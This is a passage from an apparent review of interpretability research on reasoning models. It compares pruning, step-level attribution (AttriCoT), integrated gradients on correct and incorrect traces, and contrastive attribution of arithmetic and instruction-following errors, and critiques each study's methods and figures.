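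The paper draws no conclusion from this test, because removing a head may destroy a model's ability to write well-formed text rather than its ability to reason. Another experiment tried to isolate importance specific to reasoning by subtracting each part's importance for comparable text without reasoning. The resulting ranking of heads differed from the ordinary ranking about as much as the new rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other. Removing the 1 per cent of neurons (single units within a layer) that seemed most specific to reasoning raised the loss on the reasoning by 0.42. Removing the 1 per cent with the highest ordinary importance raised it by 0.70, so a part can be essential to a model's reasoning without being specific to it.

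Single neurons are also too small for a sparsity figure to mean much. When the study scored them on two halves of the data, the rank correlation between the halves was only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. Adding up single-neuron scores doesn't help, because the effect of removing a group isn't the sum of its members' separate effects. Those separate effects summed to a reduction in loss in all 50 groups, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them.

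### Attributions between reasoning steps

Wei and colleagues study the steps of a trace instead of the network's internal parts. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt, the trace and the answer into units, such as sentences or paragraphs. It removes units, runs the model over the remaining text without generating anything new, and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. It then fits a linear model to the results:

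log-probability of unit t ≈ γₜ + Σⱼ cⱼₜ · zⱼ

Here zⱼ is 1 if earlier unit j is present and 0 if it is missing, γₜ is a constant, and the coefficient cⱼₜ is the score of unit j for unit t. The default version removes each unit once, so each score equals the fall in log-probability when that unit is missing. This is occlusion applied to steps, so it can miss the importance of a subtotal that appears twice in the trace.

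They applied the method to four reasoning models on five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. Three of the models learned from DeepSeek-R1 or its later version, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, did not. The table gives the average absolute score on GSM8K and the area under the curve that tracks the fall in log-probability as the highest-scored units are removed, up to 20 per cent of the total.

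| Model | Underlying model | Average absolute score | Area under the removal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.210 | 231 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.226 | 217 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3, 8B | 0.047 | 139 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3, 8B | 0.074 | 167 |

DS-Qwen3-8B generally had the highest normalised entropy, meaning the most diffuse attributions, followed by Qwen3-8B. These two models also had the smallest areas under the removal curve. As with raw comprehensiveness, a smaller area doesn't show that a model's attributions are less faithful. It is fairer to compare methods on the same model, and on each of the four models AttriCoT had a larger area than the other methods that Wei and colleagues tried with a similar number of runs.

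The two Qwen3 models also wrote longer traces, and Wei and colleagues note that normalised entropy only partly corrects for length. Suppose a model relies on four earlier steps, which score 1 each, and every other step has a meaningless score of 0.05. Normalised entropy then rises from 0.69 with 20 earlier steps to 0.83 with 100. If the other steps scored exactly zero, it would fall from 0.46 to 0.30 instead. The effect of length therefore depends on how much noise the scores contain.

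Two further choices make the comparison harder. Wei and colleagues merged consecutive steps in any trace with more than 100, so the longest traces had longer units. Each model's scores also come from its own traces, so a difference in entropy may come from the text as well as from how the model processes it. Running all four models over the same traces would separate these two effects.

It is still an open question whether entropy tracks accuracy. Wei and colleagues don't tabulate the four models' accuracy, and they leave to future work how a trace's structure relates to whether its answer is correct. Even with the accuracies, it would be hard to separate entropy from other differences between these models, since the two with the most spread-out importance share an underlying model and both tend to write long traces.

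The results also don't suggest that distillation has one general effect on concentration. Attributions were more spread out over steps in DS-Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-8B, but in the pruning study, importance was more concentrated over heads in the distilled models than in their instruct counterparts. Both can be true because a model can draw on many earlier steps through a few heads.

Entropy also usually fell sharply near the end of a trace, as one would expect if the last units mostly repeat a result from a few earlier ones. A study that measured only the final answer would therefore find sparser attributions than one that covered the whole trace. The prompt's influence relative to that of earlier steps was highest at the start, fell, and rose again in the middle or later part of the trace. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer, but they have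 not yet tested this.

### Correct and incorrect traces

A more direct way to test whether concentration goes with good reasoning is to compare correct and incorrect traces from the same model. Wang and colleagues did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which wrote 32 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems. They analysed the shortest correct and shortest incorrect solutions, splitting each trace into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

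They chose integrated gradients over removal because removing a step may have little effect when later steps already contain its result. In the bill example, the first step scores zero under removal even though the model used it to write the second. Integrated gradients can detect some of this indirect influence inside the network. But the text stays the same throughout the calculation, so it doesn't measure how an early step led the model to write a later one.

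They define the strength of a segment with n tokens as

Σᵢ abs(aᵢ) / √n

where the aᵢ are the scores of its tokens. In correct and incorrect traces alike, 30 to 40 per cent of the segments held about 80 per cent of the total strength. That corresponds to a Gini index of at least 0.4 to 0.5 in both. Concentration at this level of detail therefore did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The result comes from averages for one model, so it doesn't rule out a smaller difference.

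The scores did carry some information about which segments were useful. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on worked solutions, but let it learn only from segments with high strength and a mixture of positive and negative scores. When the model always chose its most probable token, its average accuracy was 46.9 per cent, compared with 45.1 per cent for training on random segments and 44.8 per cent for training on whole traces. The advantage was smaller when the model sampled its responses at random, with accuracies of 51.7, 50.8 and 50.9 per cent respectively.

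### Mathematical errors with no visible cause

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for the causes of language models' errors on four standard benchmarks. For each error, they found the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct response. Their attribution target was the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the alternative, so input tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the error and those with negative scores pushed it towards the correction. They computed the scores with AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation for transformers. When the input tokens' scores did not explain the error, they also traced the attribution through the network's layers.

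On tests of instruction-following, coding and multi-step tasks with software tools, the input scores alone showed a plausible cause for most errors. The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant words. For example, a prompt told Qwen3-0.6B not to use commas, but the key word in that instruction had no negative score when the model wrote a comma. An error like this could easily have a sparse profile, because a relevant word gets too little weight.

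On the mathematics benchmark MATH, by contrast, a substantial fraction of errors remained unexplained after both kinds of analysis. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately 1.4 and had to choose the next digit. The value is about 1.415, but the model ranked 0 above 1. The text contained all the numbers it needed, so the model probably miscalculated rather than relied on the wrong words in the text.

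Tan and colleagues blame the coarseness of their method, which gives each token one total score per layer. They suggest tracing such errors through individual neurons. That might work, but the neuron scores in the pruning study were noisy.

The scores may have been faithful even where they explained nothing. In a test on 60 errors from all four benchmarks, masking the highest-scored tokens stopped the model preferring the wrong token in every case, and took an average of 1.7 tokens. With plain gradients, it took 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7 per cent of cases. Tan and colleagues give no figure for masking random tokens, which would show how easily any masking changes the model's choice.

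The evidence on mathematics is limited in other ways. The errors came from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with its reasoning mode switched off, so they may not resemble the errors in a long reasoning trace. Only 40.7 per cent of the 91 errors, or 37 cases, had a suitable pair of tokens, but an appendix counts only 17. Whether a profile reveals a cause is also a matter of judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on only half of 16 mathematics cases. Their agreement on coding errors reached 88 per cent after they discussed the categories, but the paper gives no figure after discussion for mathematics.

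Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the instruction-following errors. These models corrected most of the errors, and the instructions' scores shifted towards the correct token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the shift is arithmetic, because the scores roughly add up to the difference between the two logits and so must become more negative overall when a model comes to prefer the correct token. A change in the instructions' share of the total would be better evidence.

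For one of the MATH errors, the attribution was highly concentrated along a few paths through the network. The largest contribution came from the special token that marks the beginning of every input, and the reasoning in the text contributed very little.
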